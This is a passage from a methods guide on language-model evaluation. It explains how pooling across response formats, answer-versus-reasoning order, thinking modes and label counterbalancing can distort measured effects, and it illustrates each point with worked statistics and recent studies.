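Dilution can also make the evidence look weaker. In the 200 replies from the responsive format, the difference of 30 points is about 4.5 times its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate. If the evaluator pools all 1,000 replies and ignores their formats, the difference of 6 points is only 1.9 times its standard error, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. The pooled test does worse because it includes the difference between formats in which the model always refunds and those in which it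 never does in the random noise. Comparing the prices within each format before averaging removes that noise and brings the ratio back to 4.5, though the estimated effect is still 6 points.

A flat row can mean that price makes no difference under that format, or that the measure has no room to show one. Mao's study had both a floor and a ceiling, with explanation length near zero in the passive format and confidence close to 100 in the delayed one. These limits are easy to see in a table, unlike a position lock, which can look like a balanced judgment when the evaluator shuffles the options.

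Pooling question types can hide part of a gain when accuracy on one type is already near 100%, as Qwen's results on Paraschou and colleagues' held-out gender questions show. On ambiguous questions, training raised Qwen's accuracy from 99.4% to 100%, the largest gain possible at 0.6 points. On questions that the text settles, accuracy rose from 88.8% to 96.9%, a gain of 8.1 points. The pooled gain was 4.4 points, roughly half the gain on the questions where Qwen had more room to improve.

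### A changing mix that produces a trend

Cancellation and dilution hide real effects, but a changing mix of formats can create a false one. Mao's trial budgets illustrate this because sessions were shorter at the two highest failure rates and the number of replies also depended on the format. In the forced format, a session of $n$ calls with failure rate $p$ yields about $np + 1$ replies, including one baseline reading. In the passive format, the software logs a reply at every call. Mao's total of 2,118 passive replies equals the number of calls plus one per session, which is $n + 1$ for a session of $n$ calls.

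Suppose that forced explanations always run to 20 words and passive replies always contain 0 words of explanation. If every reply counts equally, the average is

$$\frac{20(np + 1)}{(np + 1) + (n + 1)}.$$

| Failure rate | Calls per session | Forced replies | Passive replies | Forced share of replies | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 4.0 words |
| 0.1 | 30 | 4 | 31 | 11% | 2.3 words |
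| 0.05 | 50 | 3.5 | 51 | 6% | 1.3 words |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1.5 | 51 | 3% | 0.6 words |

The average falls by more than 80%, although forced explanations are 20 words long in every row. The within-format term is zero, so the mix term accounts for the whole decline. An evaluator who saw only the last column could easily conclude that the model loses interest in failures as they become rarer.

Mao's own pooled average also declined steadily, but the preprint doesn't state how Mao weighted it, so the illustration shows only what could have happened. If Mao averaged the replies within each format and then weighted the five formats equally, a changing mix of formats cannot explain the decline.

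Giving every session the same length would not have prevented the problem. With 50 calls at all four rates, the averages would be 3.5, 2.1, 1.3 and 0.6 words. The forced format would still yield fewer replies as failures became rarer, because a failure triggers the request. In any format where requests are triggered by an event, the number of replies depends on how often that event occurs, so the evaluator should count replies by format at each level of the variable before looking at a pooled trend.

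### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians have known for more than a century that combining data from different groups can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines the paradox as an association between two variables that appears, disappears or reverses when one divides the population into groups. The paradox is named after Edward Simpson, who discussed the following example in 1951.

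| | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

The treatment was associated with better recovery among men and among women, but not among patients as a whole. Men recovered more often than women with or without the treatment, and they made up 58% of the untreated patients but only about a third of the treated ones. The benefit in the within-format term (here, within each sex) is the same size as the disadvantage in the mix term, so the two cancel.

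In the illustration with Mao's trial budgets, the pooled data show an association that is absent within every group. This is a special case that the encyclopedia names after the statistician George Udny Yule. The encyclopedia's everyday example is that people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake with headaches, but the association disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before.

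The models tested by Paraschou and colleagues got worse on one type of question and better on the other. This is an interaction, and the paper uses the term loosely in calling it Simpson's paradox. In a true reversal, the pooled association differs in direction from the association in every group. When one group shows a loss and the other a gain, the average can't be accurate for both. This can happen even when the conditions being compared have the same mix of questions, whereas a true reversal requires the mix to differ.

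When the pooled and split figures disagree, the extra detail in the split figures doesn't make them correct. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) explains why. The table below uses the numbers from its example of a drug trial with 80 patients, relabelled as refunds.

| | Cheap kettle | Expensive kettle | Effect of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in group 1 | 7 of 10 (70%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | −10 points |
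| Replies in group 2 | 9 of 30 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | −10 points |
| All replies | 16 of 40 (40%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | +10 points |

Suppose first that group 1 is the reason-first format and group 2 is answer-first, and that the evaluator carelessly ran reason-first mostly with expensive kettles. The model refunds more often under reason-first, so the format, not the price, raises the pooled refund rate for expensive kettles. The split rows correctly show that a higher price makes refunds less likely under both formats.

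Now suppose that the evaluator used a single open format, such as "Deal with this complaint". Group 1 contains the replies in which the model volunteered a reason, and group 2 contains the rest. The model volunteered a reason for 30 of the 40 expensive kettles but for only 10 of the 40 cheap ones. If writing a reason makes the model more likely to give a refund, then price affects refunds partly through the reasons, and splitting the replies removes that part of the effect from the comparison. If the evaluator assigned prices at random, the 10-point difference in the pooled row correctly measures how much more often the model refunds expensive kettles.

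The numbers are identical in the two stories, so the evaluator cannot use a statistical test on them to decide which row to use. The evaluator has to know how the groups arose. Pearl contrasts a patient's sex, which a drug cannot change, with blood pressure, which it can. He also notes that sometimes neither the pooled nor the split figures are right, because another variable distorts both.

The price of the kettle cannot change an elicitation format that the evaluator assigns before the model replies. The price can change features of the reply, such as its length, whether it contains a reason and whether a program could read it, much as a treatment can change a patient's blood pressure but not their sex. Splitting the results by one of these features can remove part of the effect under study. It can also create a false effect, because the few cheap kettles that prompted a reason may have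 come with unusual complaints.

### What equal numbers can and cannot fix

If each format supplies the same share of the replies at every level of the variable, the mix term is zero. Averaging then cannot produce a false trend like the one in the trial-budget illustration, or a true reversal. The shares must stay constant among the replies that enter the average, and running equal numbers of sessions or calls does not guarantee this. If the counts are already unequal, the evaluator can average within each format at each level, then combine the formats with fixed weights that match the estimand. With equal weights, the trial-budget illustration gives 10 words at every failure rate. This method needs some relevant replies from every format at every level, but Mao's first run had no forced replies to failures at the three lowest failure rates.

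Having equal numbers of replies in each cell does not prevent cancellation or dilution. The tables for both already had 100 replies in every cell, and the pooled effects were still 0 and 6 points. Weighting Mistral's two types of question equally changes its pooled gain on physical appearance from 6.5 to 7.1 points, which still hides the loss of 11 points on ambiguous questions. The evaluator can find that loss only by looking at the separate rows.

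Even in a balanced design, pooling formats can make an effect look smaller when it is measured as an odds ratio, as it is in many analyses of yes-or-no outcomes. The odds of a refund are the number of refunds divided by the number of non-refunds, and the odds ratio compares the odds at two prices. Suppose a higher price raises the refund rate from 10% to 50% under one format and from 50% to 90% under another. This multiplies the odds by nine under both formats. When equal numbers of replies from each format are pooled, the rate rises from 30% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by only 5.4.

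The pooled odds ratio is therefore smaller than the odds ratio under either format, even though the formats agree and the mix never changes. In percentage points, the effect is 40 under each format and 40 when pooled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the general result to Good and Mittal (1987), who showed that a design of this kind keeps the pooled percentage-point difference within the range of the group differences, but doesn't guarantee the same for odds ratios. An evaluator who sees an odds ratio shrink after pooling should check the percentages before concluding that the formats differ.

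## Choosing which ways of asking to compare

Splitting results by format helps only if the evaluator tested the formats that matter, and nobody can test them all. An explanation can come before the answer, right after it, much later or in a batch. It can be required or volunteered, written as free text or in fixed fields, and given in the same conversation as earlier tasks or in a fresh one. These options make 32 combinations, even without changing the wording. The best way to shorten the list is to start with how people will use the model, then add only the formats needed to explain a difference between those uses.

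### What each choice may change

| Choice | What it may change | A real use it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation before the answer | The answer, because the model's reasons become part of its input | An assistant that talks a customer through the options, then recommends one |
| Explanation after the answer | The explanation, which may defend whatever answer came first | A quick verdict with a justification attached |
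| Explanation delayed | The explanation, which later events can colour | A manager asking about yesterday's refund |
| Explanations batched | The detail, because one general policy can replace twenty separate reasons | A weekly audit |
| Reply compulsory | The number of reasons, including reasons for choices that had no particular one | A rule that every refusal must come with a reason |
| Reply volunteered | Which replies contain a reason at all | Reading the logs of ordinary conversations |
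| Free text | The length, and whether a program can find the answer | A chat with a customer |
| Fixed fields | The range of replies, because the form may have no place for doubt or refusal | Software that passes the answer to another program |
| Same conversation | The answer, through earlier questions, answers and scores | A long support chat |
| Fresh conversation | The answer, by removing history that real users would supply | A service that handles each complaint separately |

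Answer-first formats are attractive when the evaluator mainly wants the answer. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a language model scored hundreds of thousands of texts. Asking for the score before the explanation cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10, presumably because the software could stop once it had the score. The scores also agreed better with human annotators' scores.

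The drawback of asking for the answer first is that the model's reasons can then contradict it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away. The prompt encouraged the model to state its conclusion first, and the reply began with advice to walk. A few lines later, the advice changed to driving because the car has to be there too.

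Explanations that a model volunteers are close to ordinary use, but they are hard to compare because replies that contain one may differ from replies that don't. In Mao's passive format, so few replies contained a confidence score that the average fluctuated between roughly 32% and 100% across failure rates.

Fixed fields make replies easier to process, but they can hide reasonable behaviour. Liang and colleagues found that one model, when asked to reason first, sometimes wrote that none of the options fitted. A program that accepts only the listed options would have to count that reply as an error or throw it away.

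The conversation around a question can affect the answer even when the question stays the same. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested language models as judges of explanations for denied requests. One judge was asked in a single prompt to rate several things, including whether following the explanation would get the request allowed and the explanation's overall quality. Its quality ratings distinguished advice that would work from advice that would not with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the same judge rated quality in a separate call, for 700 of the same explanations, the score fell to 0.89, so part of the quality rating's apparent accuracy had come from the question before it.

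### What the order of answer and explanation changes

The affordable-housing study, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, compares answer formats unusually directly. Three models answered survey questions in the role of US residents with a given political party and housing situation. Each model answered 90 matched sets of prompts in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by a choice. The resident's profile, the questions and their order stayed the same across formats.

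The comparison used four answers from each set: the resident's support for an affordable-housing development and their vote on it, both when it was an eighth of a mile from home and when it was two miles away. For each model, this gave 360 comparisons between each explanation format and the choices made without an explanation.

| Model | Agreement with direct choices, answer-first | Agreement with direct choices, reason-first | Average change in score, reason-first |
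|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% | −0.161 |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% | −0.011 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% | −0.356 |

Asking for an explanation after the choice made little difference to Qwen and Gemma, but asking for it first changed between a fifth and just over a third of the choices in all three models. The average would not have shown this for Phi. It moved by only about a hundredth of a point on a four-point scale, because 15.3% of Phi's choices became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive.

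The study ran each prompt only once per format, so it did not measure how often a model would disagree with itself if asked the same way twice. If a model picks one of two options with probability $p$, two independent draws agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. At $p = 0.88$ this is 79%, which is Phi's agreement rate for answer-first. Phi's disagreements in that format might therefore be due to chance rather than the explanation. But in the study's main experiment, Phi gave identical answers throughout at least half of the combinations of resident group and question, which makes that much randomness less likely.

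Gemma's result is easier to interpret. Two sets of choices can agree 98.6% of the time only if chance has little effect on either, so chance in the direct choices cannot explain a fall in agreement to 64.7%.

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) found that models' moral decisions also depended on whether they reasoned before or after deciding. They wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash and the model must choose which of two groups to save. When the groups differed in size, models that reasoned first scored 0.792 on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, compared with 0.641 for models that decided first.

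The order also changed the reasons models gave. A separate model sorted these into reasons about outcomes and reasons about duties, rights or fairness. The share of reasons about outcomes was 5 percentage points higher than the other share when the reasoning came first and 23 points higher when it came after the decision. Deciding first therefore led models to save fewer people, while a larger share of their reasons concerned outcomes. These results can fit together because the outcome category includes reasons such as a person's future contribution, which can favour one doctor over five criminals.

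The change in decisions is the stronger of these two results. Samway and colleagues checked the sorting model against human labels only for replies that reasoned first, and it may have been less accurate for explanations written after the decision. They also repeated prompts up to ten times when a model refused or broke the required format. If one order led to more refusals, repeating the prompts would have hidden that difference.

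An order effect can undermine one finding from an experiment while leaving another intact. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave models rules about invented objects and then revealed new facts one at a time. After each fact, it asked the models whether a conclusion still followed, and then whether the fact had strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect.

The main measure was the bias gap, which is the model's accuracy on the first question when a fact supported its existing belief minus its accuracy when a fact defeated that belief. Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order of the two questions for six models.

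| Model | Bias gap, usual order | Bias gap, reversed | Defeating facts labelled "weakening", usual order | Defeating facts labelled "weakening", reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.088 | 0.082 | 97.0% | 26.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.082 | 0.105 | 88.7% | 20.9% |
| Gemma-4-MoE | −0.007 | 0.259 | 73.2% | 28.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.597 | 0.840 | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.670 | 0.816 | 80.3% | 41.4% |
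| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.224 | 0.305 | 66.5% | 53.3% |

The bias remained when the label question came first. The gap barely changed in one model and grew in the other five, including one that had seemed unbiased. But the models' apparent understanding of the evidence mostly disappeared. In the usual order, Qwen3-32B correctly labelled 80.3% of defeating facts as weakening the conclusion but gave up the conclusion only 30.7% of the time, so its labels suggested a better understanding than its answers did. With the label question first, it labelled only 41.4% correctly.

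Sadhu and colleagues suggest that models inferred the label from the answer they had just given. This fits Gemma-4-31B, which usually dropped the conclusion and could then infer that the fact had weakened it. It fits Qwen3-32B much less well, because Qwen usually kept the conclusion and still chose the right label.

Alternatively, the label question may be harder to interpret when it comes first. Gemma-4-12B's 20.9% is below the one third expected from random guessing among three labels, and its accuracy on supporting facts also fell, from 73.7% to 22.2%. The comparison is also imperfectly matched, because reversing the questions changed which facts counted as supporting or defeating. Sadhu and colleagues classified each fact by the model's own previous answer.

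Averaging over tasks can hide the effect of asking a model for its reasons before or after its answer. Liang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads both images and text, captions with two pictures each and asked which picture matched. The first picture was always correct in one task, and the second was always correct in the other. When the model gave its reasons first, it scored 71.5% on the first task and 55.5% on the second. When it gave its answer first, it scored 42.5% and 82.5%. The averages over both tasks are 63.5% with reasons first and 62.5% with answers first.

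If every wrong answer named the other picture, the model chose the second picture 42% of the time when it gave its reasons first and 70% when it gave its answer first. The order of reasons and answer may have changed the model's bias towards one position more than its ability to match captions to pictures.

In another of their tasks, the same model decided whether a picture supported a sentence, contradicted it or left the question open. Its F1 score for contradictions, which is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms, was 79.2 out of 100 when it gave its reasons before its answer and 52.1 when it answered first. For the other two labels, the order changed the score by a point or less.

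Reasoning first can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) describes three cases in which a model correctly judged a statement about a picture when it answered first, but reversed its judgment when it reasoned first. In one case, the model's reasoning shifted from what the picture contained to what was typical of the cuisine. Because these examples were selected, they don't show how common the problem is, but they are a reason for evaluators not to treat the reason-first answer as the model's "real" one.

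Asking a model to explain its answers can affect their spread as well as their average. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to convert 11 expressions, such as "unlikely" and "almost certain", into probabilities from 0 to 100. Each model converted each expression ten times with a prompt that asked only for a number, and ten times with a prompt that also asked for a reason of three or four sentences.

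Asking for a reason usually made each model's answers more consistent, but it also increased the differences between models. However, GPT-5.4-nano gave probabilities near zero for "impossible" in some replies, 50% in others and 90% in at least one, and gpt-oss-20b sometimes estimated the chance of anyone writing the prompt itself. Several larger models became less consistent about "possible", a word that people also interpret differently.

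It isn't clear that the explanations caused any of this. Petridis and colleagues describe the second prompt as asking for an explanation before the answer, but the JSON it asks for, a layout with labelled fields, lists the number before the reason. If the models followed that order, the written reason came too late to affect the number. The prompt also introduced the JSON layout and told the models to keep the reason consistent with the number. Any of these changes, or reasoning that took place before the visible reply, could have altered the spread.

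Across these studies, the size and direction of the order effect depend on the model and the task. An evaluator therefore can't reuse a correction from another experiment and needs to run both orders on the items being evaluated.

### When the model reasons before it replies

An evaluator who wants a model's immediate answer might ask for the answer first and the explanation afterwards. With thinking switched on, this no longer works. If $t$ is the reasoning that the model writes before its visible reply, the probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ under an answer-first request $r_1$ is

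$$P(a \mid q, r_1) = \sum_t P(t \mid q, r_1)\,P(a \mid q, r_1, t).$$

This is an average over possible chains of reasoning, just as a reason-first answer is an average over possible explanations.

In 2025, Samway and colleagues asked six reasoning models only for a decision, since those models would deliberate anyway, and compared them with similar ordinary models told to reason first. The two kinds of reasoning gave different results. In Qwen3-32B's replies, reasons about duties outweighed reasons about outcomes by 23 percentage points with thinking off and a prompt to reason step by step, but the difference was only one point with thinking on.

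Thinking can also remove the effect under study. In Sadhu and colleagues' experiment, switching on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode reduced its bias gap from 0.670 to 0.008 in the usual question order. An evaluator who compared an answer-first run with thinking on to a reason-first run with thinking off would be making two large changes at once, and might attribute the difference to the wrong one.

The amount of reasoning is easy to overlook because a provider may choose it. In the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the requests didn't specify it, and two models defaulted to medium effort. DeepSeek's default was high on the company's own service but undocumented on OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many companies, so recording the model's name would not have been enough to reproduce the run.

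*Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models with the built-in thinking mode off and found that visible reasoning could still appear before the answer. This became more common as the range of possible answers widened from yes-or-no questions to multiple choice and then to open questions. A study that compares a yes-or-no format with an open one may therefore also be comparing different amounts of reasoning.

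A stricter method is to leave the model no room to write out its reasoning. For its no-reasoning condition, *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) requested only the final answer line, closed any separate reasoning channel and supplied the first few characters of that line. The model then had 48 tokens to finish the line, with no second attempt. This rules out written reasoning much more convincingly than telling the model not to reason. But it makes the task less like ordinary use, and some commercial services may not let an evaluator start the model's reply.

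Reasons written before an answer may not have determined it either. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe on models' internal activity to predict whether they would call a software tool. In some cases the probe could predict the decision with high confidence before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers adjusted the activity to push the model towards the opposite decision, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision.

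*Many Solutions, One Answer* found that models committed to a solution more gradually in puzzles with several correct solutions. It measured how committed models were to their final solution at different points in the reasoning. Typical commitment first reached 90% between 40% and 80% of the way through, depending on the model and the puzzle. The two results are compatible, since deciding whether to use a tool may take much less work than solving a puzzle. A reason-first format guarantees that the reasoning appears before the answer, but whether the model had already settled on that answer has to be checked for each task.

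### Building a matched, crossed comparison

In the earlier example of a model that handles complaints about kettles, the evaluator wants to know whether the model refunds expensive kettles more often than cheap ones, and whether that depends on how the request is worded.

The first step is to write the complaints once and use them in every format. Suppose there are 40, each in a cheap and an expensive version that differ only in the price. Reusing them lets the evaluator compare the model's answers to the same complaint across formats, and keeps unusually sympathetic customers from ending up mostly in one format. Pairing can also reveal effects that an unpaired comparison would miss. Petridis and colleagues could not firmly establish that models inflated negative expressions more than positive ones. But when they compared each model with itself, they found that the difference between the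 two kinds of expression was smaller in 13 of 19 models after they asked for a reason (p = 0.006).

Next, the evaluator arranges the formats so that each differs from the one before it in a single respect.

| Format | What the evaluator writes after the complaint | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Letter alone | "Write A or B." | Starting point |
| Answer field | "Fill in this field: answer." | The layout |
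| Answer, then reason | "Fill in these fields in order: answer, reason." | The request for a reason |
| Reason, then answer | "Fill in these fields in order: reason, answer." | The order |

Comparing the first row directly with the third would have the same problem as the study by Petridis and colleagues, where several things changed at once. The last two rows differ only in the order of reasoning and answer. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) also changed only this order and kept the task description, answer format and grading criteria fixed.

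Even a careful design may change several things at once. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined whether an earlier score influences a model that is grading a revised piece of work. One condition gave the model no history, another mentioned that the work was a revision, and the third also included an earlier score and an attempt number. Because the score and attempt number were added together, the paper claims only to have measured the effect of all the added information together. This limited claim is reasonable when real systems would supply all of that information anyway.

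The evaluator then crosses the factors, running all four formats at both prices with thinking on and off, which makes $4 \times 2 \times 2 = 16$ cells. Without crossing, the evaluator might test price only in the answer-first format and then compare formats using only cheap kettles. Neither comparison could show whether price has a different effect when reasons come first. Each added factor multiplies the number of cells, so a factor that nobody intends to study, such as the customer's name, should stay fixed or vary in the same way in every cell.

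Each reply should begin in a fresh conversation. Otherwise the explanation of the first refund becomes input to the second decision, and even in an answer-first format, every decision after the first follows an explanation. If the real system handles complaints in one long chat, the evaluator can supply the same scripted history in every cell. Delayed and batched explanations always need such a history, so they fit better in a separate comparison than in the main grid.

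The model should answer each prompt several times, with the same sampling settings. This supplies the baseline that the affordable-housing study lacked. Suppose that, for one complaint, the model chooses option $k$ with probability $p_k$ in one format and $q_k$ in another. The average rate at which replies within the same format agree, minus the rate at which replies from different formats agree, is

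$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\right) - \sum_k p_k q_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

The result is zero when the format makes no difference to the choice and positive when it does. If the model gives a refund with probability 0.9 in one format and 0.6 in the other, replies agree 82% of the time within the first format, 52% within the second and 58% across the two. The average within-format rate is 67%, so the result is 9 points. The 58% alone would greatly exaggerate the effect of format. The evaluator can estimate each rate by comparing pairs of repeated replies, never pairing a reply with itself.

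The limit on reply length should also be the same in every cell, and high enough for the longest format. With a limit of 60 tokens, a reason-first reply might end before it reaches the letter, while an answer-first reply would lose only the end of its explanation. Switching on thinking can also cut off the answer on services that count hidden reasoning towards the limit. Replies can still differ in length under the same limit, so it helps to record how many tokens each one used. If reason-first answers differ, an extra format could require unrelated text of similar length before the answer, to test whether the difference comes from the reasons or just from the additional text.

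Before running the evaluation, the evaluator should estimate how many useful replies each cell will contain. With 40 complaints and five replies to each, every cell has 200 replies and the whole design has 3,200. If the model refunds 30% of the time, a cell should contain about 60 refunds with explanations to study. If it refunds 1% of the time, a cell should contain about two and may contain none, as in the emptiest parts of Mao's first run. Two hundred replies to 40 complaints are also less informative than one reply to each of 200 different complaints, so the sample-size calculation has to allow for the repetition.

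A small pilot can provide the rates for this estimate and reveal replies that are cut off by the length limit. If the full design is too expensive, the evaluator should usually drop a format before reducing the number of complaints or repeats. The answer-field format is a good one to drop when all the real uses share one layout and the remaining formats use it too.

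## Checking that the response format is not producing the answer

Before comparing formats, the evaluator needs to know whether the model's replies in each format depend on the options at all. If a model weighs the refund against the replacement when it reasons first but always writes B when it answers first, its habit of writing B can look like an interaction between price and format.

### How swapping the options can hide a position lock

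Evaluators usually guard against a model's preference for one letter by swapping the options' labels in half of the trials. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, showed that this can make a position lock, where a model keeps choosing the same letter whichever option it labels, look like neutrality between the options. They gave 18 dilemmas to nine models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each dilemma set two values against each other, such as candour and care, and the model had to reply with one letter. Every model answered every dilemma 40 times, with each option labelled A in 20 trials and B in the other 20.

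The study used an index of how firmly a model chooses. If $P_i$ is the share of draws in which the model picks a given option in dilemma $i$, the index is

$$\frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18} 2\,|P_i - 0.5|.$$

The index is 1 if the model always picks the same option in each dilemma, and 0 if the model splits its choices evenly. Evaluators tend to take a low value to mean that the model is neutral. The table applies the index to one kettle complaint, with 20 draws under each labelling.

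| Model's behaviour | Refunds when the refund is A | Refunds when the refund is B | Overall refund rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refunds | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 1 |
| Always answers B | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 50% | 0 |
| Has no preference | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 0 |

A model that always answers B gets the same index as one with no preference. This happened with Claude Opus 4.8, which answered B in all 40 draws of one dilemma. Claude Fable 5 instead changed its letter when the labels changed, and chose the same option in 93% of draws.

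The simplest remedy is to report the results for each labelling separately, since the second and third columns distinguish all three models. Separate results also reveal weaker preferences for a letter. If a model refunds 80% of the time when the refund is A and 40% when it is B, the average is 60%, but changing the letter moves the result by 40 points.

Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as locked if the model's most common letter was the same under both labellings. Some dilemmas will meet this definition by chance. In 20 coin tosses, the probability of more heads than tails is 0.412, as is the probability of more tails than heads. Two sets of 20 tosses therefore have the same majority with probability $2 \times 0.412^2 = 0.339$, so a model with no preference would appear locked on about six of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek was locked on all 18 and Opus on 11, both more than chance would usually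 produce. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, which Won and colleagues treat as undecided.

The index also has a chance level of about 0.125, the average score for a model with no preference, because 40 random choices seldom split exactly evenly. DeepSeek scored only 0.06, which hints that it wasn't choosing at random, and it answered B in 95% of its draws.

Across the nine models, the share of locked dilemmas and the index had a correlation of −0.986. Most of this correlation follows from the definitions, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. A locked dilemma adds little to the index, so a model locked on a share $L$ of the dilemmas can score at most about $1 - L$. For Opus that ceiling is 0.39, and its index was 0.34. Won and colleagues point this out and don't test the correlation for significance.

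Calculating the index separately for locked and unlocked dilemmas is more informative. Opus scored 0.17 on its 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other seven. Sonnet scored 0.09 on its locked dilemmas and 0.87 on the others. The higher figures can't replace the overall index, because selecting dilemmas in which the letter changed also tends to select those in which the model had a clear preference. But they show that "neutral" was a poor description of either model.

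### Why a higher reading is not the true one

Won and colleagues then collected the answers again using different access methods. They had first queried Anthropic's models through the command-line program that subscribers use. This time they used the company's programming interface (API) directly, first with thinking off and then with thinking on at maximum effort. They had originally queried DeepSeek through a client that allowed it little reasoning. DeepSeek's API returned nothing without a reasoning allowance, so there is no API result for it with thinking off.

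| Model | Index, original client | Index, direct API | Index, thinking on | Share of dilemmas locked, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.61, 0.39, 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.50, 0.28, 0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 | none | 0.63 | 1.00, none, 0.22 |

The low readings clearly depended on how the models were accessed, but the reason is less clear. For Opus and Sonnet, the whole rise in the index came from changing the client, with thinking off in both clients. An added system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) may have caused this. When Won and colleagues added a typical agent-style system prompt to the direct API, the share choosing a given option moved by 17 points per dilemma for Opus and 13 for Sonnet. But the prompt did not bring Opus any closer to its answers through the original client,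 so the experiment shows only that a system prompt can change answers in this way.

Won and colleagues argue that a model's choices have no single true value because they depend on the conditions of measurement, so they don't call the reading with thinking on the true one. An unlocked reading is valid for the conditions under which it was taken, but a locked one is invalid because it measures the letter. Their other results support this view. Even at maximum effort, Opus wrote out its reasoning in only 127 of 720 draws, and never did so for nine of the dilemmas. Translating the dilemmas from Korean into English raised its direct-API index from 0.66 to 0.82.

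More reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem either. With Claude Opus 5 and English prompts, raising the effort setting increased the share of draws with reasoning from zero to 22%, but the index stayed between 0.93 and 0.96. There was little lock to remove, since at most one dilemma was locked at any setting. Across all the dilemmas, about half of the model's answers were A. This does not mean the model was undecided. A model with firm preferences would give the same total, because swapping the labels makes its preferred option A in half of the draws and B in the other half.

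### Reverse-keyed questions and response bias

Many evaluators ask for a rating or a yes-or-no answer instead of a choice between labelled options. A model can then favour high numbers or agree with everything, and swapping the option letters won't reveal it. Psychologists handle the same problem in people by using reverse-keyed items, which are worded so that agreement counts in the opposite direction. On a scale of neuroticism, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. A person who agrees with both is showing a response bias, a tendency to answer in one direction regardless of the question.

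Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this method to 56 models. They gave each one a 300-item personality questionnaire, with answers from 1 to 5, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. They describe the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

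Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The key $k_j$ is $+1$ for an ordinary item and $-1$ for a reverse-keyed one, so the trait pushes the two kinds of answer in opposite directions while the bias pushes both the same way. If $F$ is a model's average answer to the ordinary items and $R$ its average answer to the reverse-keyed ones, the estimates are

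$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F - R), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(F + R) - m.$$

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the ordinary neuroticism items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is $3 + (4.2 - 3.4)/2 = 3.4$, slightly above the midpoint, and its bias estimate is $(4.2 + 3.4)/2 - 3 = 0.8$, a marked preference for high numbers. An evaluator who used only the ordinary items would score the model 4.2 and call it anxious, while one who used only the reverse-keyed items, flipping the scale as usual, would score it $6 - 3.4 = 2.6$ and call it fairly calm.

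Five of the 56 real models gave the same number to every item. For a model that always answers 4, the formulas give a trait of 3 and a bias of 1.

To find out what makes respondents differ, Meyer and colleagues correlated $F$ with $R$. The correlation $\rho$ is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high $F$ then have a low $R$, and positive if they differ mainly in response bias. Under the response equation, and ignoring the small noise left after averaging, bias accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variation. For neuroticism, $\rho$ was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, which gives 9% and 84%. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% between models. Leaving out the five models that never changed their answer lowers the range for models only to about 78% to 87%.

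These percentages describe differences between models, so if every model were equally calm, calmness would contribute nothing to them, even if the trait were real. The models don't seem to have shared a strong trait here, since their trait estimates clustered near the midpoint. The calculation also assumes that trait and bias are unrelated, and that bias moves both kinds of answer by the same amount.

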